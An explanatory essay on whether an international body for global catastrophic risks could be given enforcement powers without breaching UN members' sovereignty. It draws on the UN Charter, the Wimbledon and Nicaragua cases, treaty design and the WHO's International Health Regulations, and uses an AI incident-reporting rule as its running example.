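# Whether a Global Risk Body Can Be Made Enforceable Without Breaching the Sovereignty of UN Member States

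## What a global risk body is and what the UN Charter allows

A global risk body is an international institution that assesses risks able to cause worldwide catastrophe and advises or directs states about them. No institution yet does this for all such risks together, though scholars and UN officials have drawn up several plans for one. A standard objection to these plans is that a body able to compel states seems to breach their sovereignty, while one without that power seems ineffective because governments could disregard its reports. Sovereignty here means a state's legal independence and its right to govern its own territory without outside command. How far the objection holds depends on what the body does and on what states have already accepted in the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the UN and now has 193 parties.

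### The risks and the gaps in their governance

Definitions of a global catastrophic risk differ. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, define it as any risk that plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, use a higher threshold, a global collapse of civilisation or human extinction. By their figures, the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 1 to 2%, and the Black Death killed about 13%. The Black Death therefore meets Rhodes and Kemp's definition but not Bressler and Alstott's, because civilisation survived it. Under either definition, a global risk body deals mostly with events that have never happened, so unlike an aviation regulator,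 it cannot base its advice on a long record of past cases.

Rhodes and Kemp wrote their survey in 2019, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They mapped the treaties, organisations and expert networks that deal with eight hazards, and with two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. They concluded that international law covers a few of the risks, climate change and nuclear weapons above all, but usually without clear means of enforcement, and that it barely touches several others. For the eight hazards their findings come down to this:

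| Hazard | Main arrangements in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Talks on autonomous weapons; voluntary principles; self-governance by companies | International law on the development of advanced AI; limits on autonomous weapons and cyberwar |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical warfare | International Health Regulations; separate conventions on biological and chemical weapons | Verification for biological weapons; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
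| Climate change | UN Framework Convention; Paris Agreement; Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Strong compliance mechanisms; a response to tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity | Binding rules on research and deployment |
| Nuclear war | Arms treaties; safeguards checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Further disarmament; preparation for the aftermath |
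| Asteroid impact | Detection and warning networks around a UN committee on outer space | Plans for surviving an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Scientific networks | An organisation with a mandate; a standard alert scale |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | Any established way of spotting them |

The AI row is the most out of date, because the UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and taken other steps. The most instructive contrast is in the row on biological and chemical weapons. Each of the two conventions prohibits a whole class of weapons and legally binds the states that join it, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation that checks compliance. At the time, that organisation had about 500 staff, inspectors and a budget of around €70 million a year. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no system of verification,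 because attempts to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s.

Rhodes and Kemp also note that no central body has the power to foresee these risks or coordinate responses to them. In their closing recommendations, printed in full in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they suggest work on "tail risk treaties", under which states would quickly step up action once early warnings of catastrophic change appeared. They think a coordinating body across the UN system could be useful if action on one risk turns out to make another worse, but they do not propose a world regulator. Their one clear success story is the protection of the ozone layer, which they attribute largely to the agreement's enforcement mechanism and its trade restrictions against states outside it.

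For its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in governments, companies, universities and civil society across 136 countries. Averaged over 28 risks, respondents gave international institutions 4.7 for identifying risks and 4.1 for reducing them. These are opinions, and the difference is modest, but it is larger for climate change (5.5 and 4.6) than for AI and other frontier technologies (4.2 and 4.0). If the respondents are right, institutions understand climate change fairly well but do too little about it, while their understanding of AI is weak enough that a body that only assessed risks would still fill a gap. Respondents also put the erosion of state sovereignty among the five risks for which institutions are least prepared, although they ranked it only 23rd of 28 in importance. Some people would therefore see a global risk body that weakened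 sovereignty as worsening one of the risks it was meant to reduce.

### Five things such a body may do

An invented example helps to separate the powers that people have in mind when they speak of a "strong" or a "weak" body. Suppose a global risk body recommends that states make AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. Around that recommendation the body might do any of five things:

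1. **Assess.** It collects and weighs evidence on how often AI systems cause serious incidents and how often developers keep them quiet.
2. **Recommend.** It advises states to require reports within 72 hours.
3. **Make rules.** It adopts the 72-hour limit as a rule that states have a legal duty to follow. Such a rule is binding, whether or not anything happens to a state that ignores it.
4. **Judge.** It decides whether a particular state has broken the rule, for instance by letting a developer wait three weeks.
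5. **Enforce.** It imposes a cost on that state, such as the loss of a vote or a restriction on trade.

In the example so far, the body has only assessed and recommended. The complaint about powerlessness applies to a body that stops there, while the complaint about sovereignty applies to one that makes rules, judges or enforces. How far the sovereignty complaint applies depends on which of these powers the body has, since it might be able to make rules but not to punish anyone for breaking them. The recommendation also reaches companies only indirectly, because the body addresses governments. Each government would have to pass a law for the developers on its own territory, which is the kind of matter that states regard as their own.

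### What the Charter permits

The United Nations Charter is a treaty, so its provisions bind every member, and a few of them determine how far a UN-based risk body could go. Article 2(1) bases the UN on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". This equality is legal, meaning that each member has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size or wealth, and none has a general right to give another orders.

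Under Article 2(7), nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", or requires members to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. How a government regulates its own companies seems clearly to be such a matter, and a 72-hour rule from the UN would immediately draw objections on this ground. But the article restrains only the UN, so states remain free to agree by treaty how each will regulate its companies. It also does not prevent enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace.

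The General Assembly, in which all members sit, has a wide remit but little power to compel. Under Articles 10 to 14 it may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, start studies and make recommendations, but it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks for them. Its recommendations to states create no legal duty. Its power over the budget is an exception, because Article 17 lets it divide the UN's expenses among the members. Under Article 19, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Article 22 allows the Assembly to set up subsidiary organs it needs for its functions, and proposals for a new panel usually rely on this article.

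The UN Charter gives the power to compel states to the Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25, all UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If these would be inadequate or have proved so, the Council may take action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Each of these steps needs nine votes and, under Article 27(3), the agreement of the permanent members, so any one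 of them can veto it.

The Council can make recommendations as well as binding decisions, and a resolution's wording sometimes leaves unclear which it contains. In *Binding or Not?*, Olvera Amado examines the test that the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, proposed in its advisory opinion on Namibia for identifying binding resolutions. Lawyers still dispute that test. Olvera Amado would look at a resolution's language, the Charter provisions cited in it, and how states and the Council behave afterwards.

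The International Court of Justice decides cases between states. Under Article 94 of the Charter, every UN member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If it fails to comply, the other party may go to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. Any permanent member of the Council can veto those measures.

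The General Assembly could endorse the 72-hour recommendation by a vote, but no state would have to act on it. The Security Council could in principle make it binding. Its most obvious route would be to determine that unreported AI incidents threaten the peace, which is a stretch for most incidents, and then to avoid a veto from any of its five permanent members. Those five include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are. If the Council did impose the rule as an enforcement measure, an objecting state could hardly rely on Article 2(7). Nor could it easily claim that it had never consented, since it accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. The Charter therefore already allows compulsion, but a few governments can block it, and most risk policy does not fit the subject matter for which it is allowed.

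States can also write rules outside these procedures. A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s summary of the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Soft law is written international guidance, standards or declarations that create no legal duty of their own, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security agreement that its signatories deliberately kept non-binding. The 72-hour recommendation would be soft law if the Assembly endorsed it, but if states put it into a treaty, it would bind those that ratified the treaty.

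### A full proposal: the International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks

Most people who design global risk bodies have chosen the softer end of this range. Day (2024), writing for the United Nations University about the UN's Summit of the Future, sorts the main proposals into three groups: a central authority or even a world government, a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, and an envoy or similar office for future generations. Day regards a single world regulator as politically impossible. Even a much milder proposal, an "Emergency Platform" that the UN Secretary-General would convene during global shocks, had been contentious among states. The idea Day kept hearing at consultations was the scientific panel, usually phrased as "we need an IPCC for existential risks".

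Bressler and Alstott have worked out that idea in detail as an International (or Intergovernmental) Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks. They would have the General Assembly create it by resolution, as a subsidiary organ, so no parliament would have to ratify it. They point to the 1988 resolution in which the Assembly endorsed the IPCC, and to the IPCC's small budget, roughly $4.5 million a year in the figures they cite.

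Each participating country would appoint one delegate to a Delegates Assembly, to serve as both its diplomatic and its scientific representative. The delegates would elect a chair and three vice-chairs to run the panel. They would also elect a five-member board for each working group, with at least two members from developing economies and two from developed ones. Bressler and Alstott outline two working groups. One would report on particular risks, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI and asteroids. The other would study questions that apply across risks, such as forecasting methods, the ethics of cost-benefit analysis and the available legal tools. The groups would publish reports throughout a five-year cycle, and each would publish a summary of its work at the end. The IPCC, by comparison, produces one very large assessment every five to eight years.

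A report would take shape like this. A working group's board proposes a topic, and delegates have a month to vote on it; 90% must approve, not counting delegates who miss the deadline. Volunteer experts then spend about a year reviewing published research, but do no research of their own. Outside experts criticise the draft, and a review monitor appointed by neither the authors nor their working group makes sure the authors respond. The second draft comes with a technical summary and a summary for policymakers, and only the latter contains policy recommendations. Delegates have two months to comment. They also vote yes or no on each recommendation, and the authors see the tally before making their final changes. Finally, delegates vote on whether to endorse the findings as a whole, the technical summary section by section, and the summary for policymakers line by line, with 90% approval required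 in each vote.

The threshold is the same for science and for policy, and only the amount of text under vote changes. If all 193 UN members took part and voted, 174 would have to approve each line, so any 20 could strike it out. That is looser than the IPCC's practice, in which governments approve summaries by consensus, and no state would hold a veto on its own. But the test is still demanding, and it is hard to reconcile with Bressler and Alstott's aim that the panel report disagreement among experts, including unlikely and extreme possibilities, without pressing for consensus. The sentences that ministers are most likely to read would need the approval of nine governments in ten, which would probably make the advice more cautious than the science behind it.

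Critics also worry that a new panel modelled on the IPCC might become an easy political target for opponents of "globalist" expertise. The IPCC developed when governments were keener on cooperation, and climate policy still fell short of what its findings implied. Defenders reply that climate politics would have polarised without the IPCC, and that its reports have made the basic findings hard to deny in public. Both points seem fair, but neither shows whether governments would act on such a panel's recommendations.

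The panel performs only two of the five functions, assessing and recommending. Bressler and Alstott compare it to people who survey a forest and advise on precautions but leave the firefighting to others. They give it no power to adopt binding rules, no inspectors and no penalties. An Assembly resolution could not readily add these, because the Assembly sets up subsidiary organs to perform its own functions, and its functions towards member states on matters like these are to study, discuss and recommend. A panel with power to bind would need its own treaty or the backing of the Security Council. As designed, the panel leaves little room for the sovereignty objection, but it is very vulnerable to the objection that it is powerless.

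The summary for policymakers in a report on AI includes the 72-hour reporting recommendation. Once 174 delegates approve the line and the panel publishes it, the recommendation has about as much international backing as advice can have. But a government that voted for it and then passed no reporting law would have broken no obligation, and the plan gives nobody the job of checking whether governments have passed one.

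## When an international rule breaches sovereignty

Suppose states wanted more than a panel that advises, and gave a global risk body the power to penalise a government whose AI developers take longer than 72 hours to report serious incidents. Critics would then have a simple argument against it:

1. A body is enforceable only if it can impose costs on a disobedient state.
2. Imposing costs on a state over its internal conduct breaches its sovereignty.
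3. So an enforceable body breaches sovereignty.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows for any body that deals with states' internal conduct, which is the subject of most risk policy. The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a rule is enforceable only if some procedure can impose a penalty for breaking it. But a treaty can leave the penalty to a court or to the other members instead of the body itself. The penalty can also be the loss of a benefit, such as a vote in the General Assembly, rather than a fine or a raid. The second premise treats all these penalties alike, and it is much harder to defend.

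### Four meanings of sovereignty

Part of the difficulty is the word itself. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes four meanings:

- **Interdependence sovereignty** is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as goods, money, people and diseases.
- **Domestic sovereignty** is the structure of authority inside a state and its ability to control what happens there.
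- **Vattelian sovereignty**, after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory, in law and in fact. Many writers call it Westphalian, after the peace of 1648, though Krasner thinks that peace had almost nothing to do with it.
- **International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states as an independent equal that can make agreements.

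A state can have one of these kinds of sovereignty without another. During the Cold War, other states recognised the governments of eastern Europe while the Soviet Union controlled much of their domestic politics. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, but it could keep its Vattelian sovereignty as long as no outsider tried to run its institutions. The members of the European Union chose to give up some Vattelian sovereignty when they used their international legal sovereignty to make treaties that created a court and a monetary authority above them.

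Sovereignty in the usual legal sense combines the Vattelian and international legal meanings. Different ways of enforcing the 72-hour rule would touch different meanings:

| Measure against a state that breaks the rule | Sovereignty it touches |
|---|---|
| The body suspends the state's vote | None of the four directly; the state loses a benefit of membership |
| Other members stop selling it AI chips | Interdependence at most; fewer goods reach it, but its authority at home is intact |
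| An international court rules against it | Vattelian, because an outsider judges its domestic policy |
| Inspectors enter its AI laboratories | Vattelian, because outsiders exercise authority on its territory |
| The body fines its developers directly | Vattelian and domestic, because the companies now answer to two authorities |
| Other states withdraw recognition | International legal |

A measure can affect sovereignty in one of these senses without breaching a legal right. Krasner argues that outsiders have always interfered in states' affairs, in the name of minority rights, sound finances or international security, and that sovereignty never had a golden age. His examples include the committees of foreign bondholders that regulated finance in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century. A critic of global risk bodies can fairly answer that violations do not become lawful by being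 frequent. Finding out which measures are unlawful requires looking at court decisions.

### Consent and the S.S. Wimbledon

Lawyers usually reply to the sovereignty objection that a state cannot complain of being held to a rule it has agreed to. The classic authority is the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

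In March 1921 the Wimbledon, an English steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal in Germany with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The canal's director turned it away because Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either. The ship waited while diplomats argued, then went through the Danish straits instead, losing thirteen days in all. Article 380 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it, so Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued.

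Germany's defence resembled the modern sovereignty objection. Germany argued that the rights of a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not renounce in advance. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a state that accepts a treaty duty restricts how it exercises its sovereign rights but does not abandon its sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". The judges also noted that states had opened the Suez and Panama canals to foreign warships and to cargoes of arms, under arrangements meant to be permanent, and nobody had thought that this compromised the neutrality of the Ottoman Empire or the United States.

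The Court did give sovereignty some weight. Because Article 380 limited Germany's rights over a canal on its own soil, the judges accepted that they should read any doubtful wording narrowly. The majority found the wording clear, though two judges and the judge appointed by Germany dissented. The same approach could matter to a global risk body, because a reluctant government could dispute a treaty duty to report AI incidents "promptly" much more easily than a duty to report them within 72 hours.

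The Court ordered Germany to pay about 140,750 French francs within three months, with 6% interest. The four governments had also asked for 10% interest if Germany paid late, but the judges refused, saying that the Court "neither can nor should contemplate such a contingency". The case shows that a state can consent to a binding rule and to a judge, but the judgment set no penalty for ignoring it. The reasoning seems to extend to penalties, since a promise to accept a penalty is also an international engagement. A state would have to make that promise in addition to accepting the 72-hour rule.

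A state can also lose sovereignty through an arrangement it consented to, which defenders of consent sometimes understate. In a 1903 treaty, one of the arrangements the Court cited, Panama granted the United States, in perpetuity, all the powers it would have in the canal zone "if it were the sovereign". Panama used its legal sovereignty to give up nearly all its Vattelian sovereignty over the zone. The grant may have been lawful, but Panamanians could still reasonably say that they had lost something important.

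### Coercion and economic pressure

Where a state has not consented, the leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It had also mined Nicaraguan ports and cut off most trade with the country.

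Under the Court's test, an intervention is unlawful if it bears on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and uses coercion to influence those choices. Support for the contras plainly met both conditions.

Consent matters to the first part because a state that has accepted an obligation is no longer entirely free on that matter. The Court saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself even on whether to hold free elections, and described such a state as "sovereign for the purpose of accepting a limitation of its sovereignty in this field". It also held that international law limits a state's weapons only where that state has accepted a limit. By analogy, a state may let its developers report AI incidents when they like unless it has ratified a treaty rule on reporting, such as the 72-hour rule.

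The judges did require a legally binding commitment. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua's new government of breaking promises about elections that it made when it took power in 1979. The Court found that Nicaragua had made a political pledge but no legal undertaking. It added that even a legal undertaking would have been owed to the Organization of American States, which alone could have monitored it, so the United States would have had no right to enforce it on its own. A treaty on AI incidents would therefore need to specify who judges breaches and who enforces the rules, or a powerful member might take on both roles itself.

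The Court's treatment of economic pressure fits the second premise less well. The United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and, on 1 May 1985, imposed a general trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention. The Court was "unable to regard" them as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It explained that a state does not have to keep trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it.

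The embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and Nicaragua. Either country could end the treaty on one year's notice, but the United States gave notice on the same day it announced the embargo, so it was still bound. It also could not rely on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, because the Court held that one party alone could not judge what was necessary.

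So chip-exporting states could probably refuse to sell to a country because of its AI policy, even without its consent, unless a trade agreement forbade it. It is uncertain how far this goes, because the Court gave almost no reasons for its finding on economic measures and left aside possible breaches of world trade rules. Much heavier pressure might well count as coercion. The rule also favours large economies, since an American embargo hurts Nicaragua far more than a Nicaraguan one would hurt the United States.

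The second premise is therefore too broad. Imposing a cost breaches a state's sovereignty when it coerces the state on a matter the state is still free to decide. The conclusion that every enforceable body breaches sovereignty also fails, at least for bodies whose members have agreed to the rules and penalties.

### Where consent is weakest

Much therefore depends on consent, which may be less than full even when a government has signed. A government that ratifies the 72-hour rule knows what it is accepting, but it knows much less if the treaty also lets the body write further rules.

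Sean Hagan, a former general counsel of the International Monetary Fund, calls a power of this kind "enabling authority" in *International Organizations and the Development of International Law*, and describes it as a form of delegation. Members accept a general duty in the treaty, and the organisation later decides what the duty requires, without amending the treaty. The Security Council is one of his examples. Members agreed in the Charter to assist UN action against threats to peace, and the Council has specified that duty case by case ever since, at times by writing general rules for all states. In 2003 it required every member to prevent private creditors from seizing Iraq's assets, so that Iraq could restructure its debts, a duty that few governments can have expected when they ratified the Charter in 1945.

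Hagan adds that such a power does not normally allow an organisation to create entirely new obligations, only to give effect to one already in the treaty. If a treaty required prompt reporting of AI incidents, the body could set the deadline at 72 hours and later shorten it to 24, but it could not start requiring licences for training large AI models. This restriction is weaker when the original duty is vague. Under a duty to "reduce catastrophic risk", nearly any rule could pass as a detail, and it would be hard to argue that states had meaningfully agreed to it.

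Consent also outlasts the government that gave it. A treaty binds the state, so a party that wins an election by promising to scrap AI reporting inherits the duty to require it. The law is fairly clear, and the Wimbledon judges did not object to commitments that states had intended to be perpetual. The democratic objection is stronger, because today's voters may never have had a say. Most people accept that public debt binds later voters in the same way, but a loan is eventually repaid, whereas a permanent rule about a fast-changing technology may stop making sense while it still binds. Even the Panamanian grant "in perpetuity" lasted less than a century. The United States agreed in 1977 to give up the canal, and did so in 1999.

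A harder problem is consent under pressure, and the Wimbledon case is itself an example. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power with little choice. Krasner lists Versailles among the peace treaties that violated the model of the sovereign state, and he describes four ways in which such violations come about:

- In a **convention**, rulers accept outside scrutiny of their policies, for instance on human rights, whatever other states do.
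- In a **contract**, they accept limits on condition that the other parties keep their side of the bargain.
- In **coercion**, a stronger state leaves a weaker one worse off, through threats it may resist or through moves that undercut its bargaining position.
- In **imposition**, the weaker state has no real option but to comply.

On Krasner's account, international legal sovereignty is compatible with any agreement that a state enters without coercion. Rulers enter conventions and contracts because they expect to gain, while coercion and imposition leave someone worse off.

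Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Lawyers usually take "force" to mean armed force, so economic pressure does not make a treaty void. If the main chip-exporting states threatened to cut off a poorer country's existing supplies unless it joined the 72-hour treaty, that would be coercion in Krasner's sense, but the treaty would probably be valid. If they instead offered it new supplies for joining, that would be a contract in his sense. In practice, the threat and the offer can be hard to tell apart, especially when the country depends on the exporters for all its advanced chips.

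### Three treaties compared

How serious these problems are depends largely on whether a state can leave and who can change the rules. Three hypothetical treaties each have the 72-hour rule, a tribunal, and suspension of voting rights as a penalty. Five years after they enter into force, most members want to shorten the limit to 24 hours, but one member has just elected a government that wants no reporting rule.

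The first treaty allows exit on one year's notice, as the treaty between Nicaragua and the United States did. If the new government gives notice, it must enforce the 72-hour rule for only another twelve months. Changing the limit would require each state's agreement, so the 24-hour version never applies to it. A sovereignty complaint is hard to sustain here, because any member that stays is in effect renewing its consent. Enforcement is weak, however, because no state will accept a penalty that it finds worse than leaving. A government that expects trouble at its largest AI company can also give notice early.

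The second treaty has no exit, so the objecting state remains bound by the 72-hour rule indefinitely, although nobody can impose the 24-hour limit on it. The Wimbledon judgment suggests that this is lawful. The lack of an exit makes penalties harder to escape, but it does not make a government determined to break the rule comply, and cautious governments would be less likely to join. Those that did join would be binding their successors to a rule about technology that nobody can yet describe.

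The third treaty lets members **change the rules by majority vote**. The majority adopts the 24-hour limit, which then binds the objecting state even though it voted against it. That state agreed to the voting procedure but never to this rule. States do accept such arrangements, since the European Union makes many of its laws by qualified majority, though Krasner counts this as a departure from the sovereign state model. Whether the rule breaches sovereignty depends largely on whether the treaty also allows exit. An outvoted state that is free to leave gives some consent by staying, but without that freedom, one signature could commit a country to any number of rules that it opposed.

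All three treaties are compatible with the legal sovereignty of a state that joined freely, but the third without an exit is the hardest to defend as self-government. Its drafters could make it easier to defend by limiting majority votes to technical details such as time limits. They could also let a state reject a new rule before a deadline, as the World Health Organization's health rules do.

### The Emergency Platform and the political objection

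Governments and commentators also invoke sovereignty against bodies that could not compel anyone. One example is the Emergency Platform, which proved contentious at the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed it in 2021 and gave the details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). It would be a set of protocols, not a standing organisation. After a shock such as a pandemic, a major cyberattack or an accident with a biological agent, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and experts to coordinate a response.

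Guterres asked the General Assembly for a "standing authority" to convene the platform automatically whenever a shock was large enough. He would decide whether a shock qualified after consulting the Assembly's president, the relevant national authorities and others. Each platform would run for a limited period, which he could extend. Participants would make commitments, such as money or policy changes, and would have to "accept accountability" for them. The plan contained no power to make rules for states or penalise them, and it included a promise to respect their sovereignty fully.

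Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, nevertheless called it a "stunning attempted power grab". He argued that the platform would weaken national governments and pressure them into cooperating with its "decrees". Peter Hoffman and Richard Ponzio replied for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, that taking part was voluntary and the platform's decisions would not be legally binding, but they accepted that the rules for closing a platform down needed more thought.

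Hoffman and Ponzio are right on the legal question. A meeting that a government may decline to attend does not coerce it, so the platform would not count as unlawful intervention under the Nicaragua test. But Schaefer's worry about pressure does not depend on legal force. The plan would have let one official declare a global emergency, choose the participants, prolong the arrangement and hold governments publicly to their pledges. Those powers carry real influence over the agenda, which a government might reasonably want to keep for itself even though losing it would violate none of its rights.

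UN members dropped the platform while negotiating the Pact for the Future, the declaration they adopted in September 2024. An earlier draft, quoted by the blogger cocotteminute in *Future Pact*, was already milder than Guterres's plan. Under that draft, he was only to submit protocols for convening "emergency platforms", which member states would then consider. Action 54 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, as adopted, does not mention a platform. In it, member states asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to stronger responses, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". They upheld his existing role in convening them during crises, but put "national ownership and consent" first among the principles for future responses.

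The blogger credits Russia with the change, but one blog is weak evidence, and other governments may also have had doubts. On the day of adoption, Russia and six co-sponsors, including Iran, Syria and North Korea, proposed an amendment. According to *Pact for the Future*, a news report from UN DESA, the UN's economic and social affairs department, the amendment called for non-intervention in any issue of national sovereignty. The African Group opposed it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) records 143 votes against the amendment, 7 in favour and 15 abstentions. Digital Watch's *Opening & Plenary segment* says the vote was on a motion to take no action on the amendment. If so, most states were refusing to reopen the text, and their votes are little evidence of what they thought of non-intervention. Even without the amendment, the Pact already contained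 a reference to consent and no platform.

The follow-up has been modest. By mid-2025, UN officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper on existing mechanisms, according to the UN progress page *Action 54(a)*. They planned to consult member states in the last quarter of that year.

In his book on sovereignty, Krasner argues that rulers have acted to stay in power, not out of loyalty to abstract international principles. If he is right, governments will probably defend their control over decisions whether or not the law protects it. The designers of a global risk body therefore cannot expect to avoid the sovereignty objection simply by making the body advisory.

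## Why a binding rule may still go unenforced

Even an advisory body attracts the sovereignty objection, so the designers of a global risk body may feel they have little to lose by asking for binding rules. Governments do accept such rules, though often without any penalty for breaking them. The closest existing model is in public health, where nearly every state has a legal duty to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. The regulations that create this duty contain no penalty for a government that fails to report.

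### Binding, enforceable and obeyed

A rule can be binding, enforceable, or obeyed by states without being either of the other two.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, so the ban on germ weapons was binding on it. It still ran a vast germ weapons programme in secret. The convention had no inspectors, and any complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

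Norway's whaling shows that a state can face a penalty for ignoring a rule that does not legally bind it. Norway objected in time to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling, so the ban never bound it, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in 1993. A US law still allowed the president to restrict imports from countries whose whaling undermined the ban. The US government formally named Norway under that law, but President Clinton decided against sanctions.

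States sometimes follow a rule that carries no duty or penalty. In 1884, delegates from 25 countries met in Washington and recommended Greenwich as the prime meridian. No country had to comply or could be punished for refusing, but over the following decades almost all of them adopted Greenwich, because maps and timetables are more useful when they match. France held out until 1911. A country gained very little by keeping its own meridian, whereas the Soviet leadership evidently thought it gained a good deal from its secret weapons.

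### How the International Health Regulations take effect

WHO's members adopted the first version of what are now the International Health Regulations in 1951. They adopted the present version in 2005, after the SARS outbreak had shown how narrow the old one was. China disclosed little about SARS for months, but it broke no duty to notify, because the earlier Regulations required notification only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 text covers any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause.

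Most treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them. The Regulations are an opt-out rule, which means that a text adopted by the World Health Assembly, where all WHO members sit, binds every member except those that reject it by a deadline. The latest amendments show how this works in practice:

- On 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus.
- On 19 September 2024 WHO's Director-General formally notified governments, which started the clock.
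- Governments then had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or to enter a reservation against part of them.
- On 19 September 2025 the amendments took effect for every party that had not objected, apart from a few states still under an older timetable.

The older timetable allowed 18 months for rejection and 24 for entry into force. The Assembly shortened both periods in 2022, but Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so the longer periods still applied to them.

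Under this procedure a government can acquire new duties by doing nothing. That is a weak form of consent, although each state accepted the procedure in advance and can reject amendments. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said that their parliaments had to approve new international duties first and that they intended to withdraw their rejections after a vote. The other four (Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States) seem to have had political reasons. So the shorter deadline, which members introduced to bring amendments into force faster, may have led some willing governments to reject them. A body writing rules for AI would face the same trade-off, since it would need short deadlines to keep up with a technology that changes monthly, but legislatures need more time to approve new duties.

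### What states must report, and what WHO can do about silence

When a government learns of a suspicious outbreak, it must answer four questions in an annex to the Regulations. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread internationally? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. It must always notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox.

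Another annex requires states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government working at that speed has about 72 hours in all to assess and notify. But the duty to notify starts only once the government has made its own assessment, which a reluctant government can delay. A 72-hour rule for AI incidents would have the same weakness if the clock started only when a government accepted that an incident was serious.

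WHO can act without a notification. It may ask a state to verify reports from other sources, such as journalists or foreign doctors. The state then has 24 hours to give a first reply and supply the information it has. If the state declines WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. This is about as much pressure as the Regulations allow, but it can be considerable because those governments may restrict travel in response.

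The Regulations are much weaker on disputes. A state that accuses another of hiding an outbreak must first try negotiation or some other peaceful means. If that fails, the two may agree to ask the Director-General for help. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have both declared they accept it, and the Regulations set no penalty for losing.

### Emergency recommendations and the new committee

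The Director-General may declare a public health emergency of international concern and, since the 2024 amendments, a higher alert called a pandemic emergency. An expert committee advises, but the Director-General decides, even if the state where the outbreak began disagrees. After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed. They may cover quarantine, vaccination, border screening or refusing entry to travellers.

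States have no duty to carry out WHO's temporary recommendations, which the International Health Regulations define as "non-binding advice". A WHO declaration has concrete consequences mainly through commitments others have made, such as contracts written to take effect when WHO declares a pandemic. States do have some duties when they go beyond WHO's advice. A government whose extra measures delay international travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must give WHO its scientific reasons and review the measures within three months. WHO may ask the government to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

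On 30 January 2020 WHO declared the new coronavirus an emergency and advised against travel restrictions. The next day the United States announced restrictions on travellers from China, and dozens of other countries introduced similar restrictions. Some of those measures may have been wise, but they show how little power WHO has over a government that disagrees with it.

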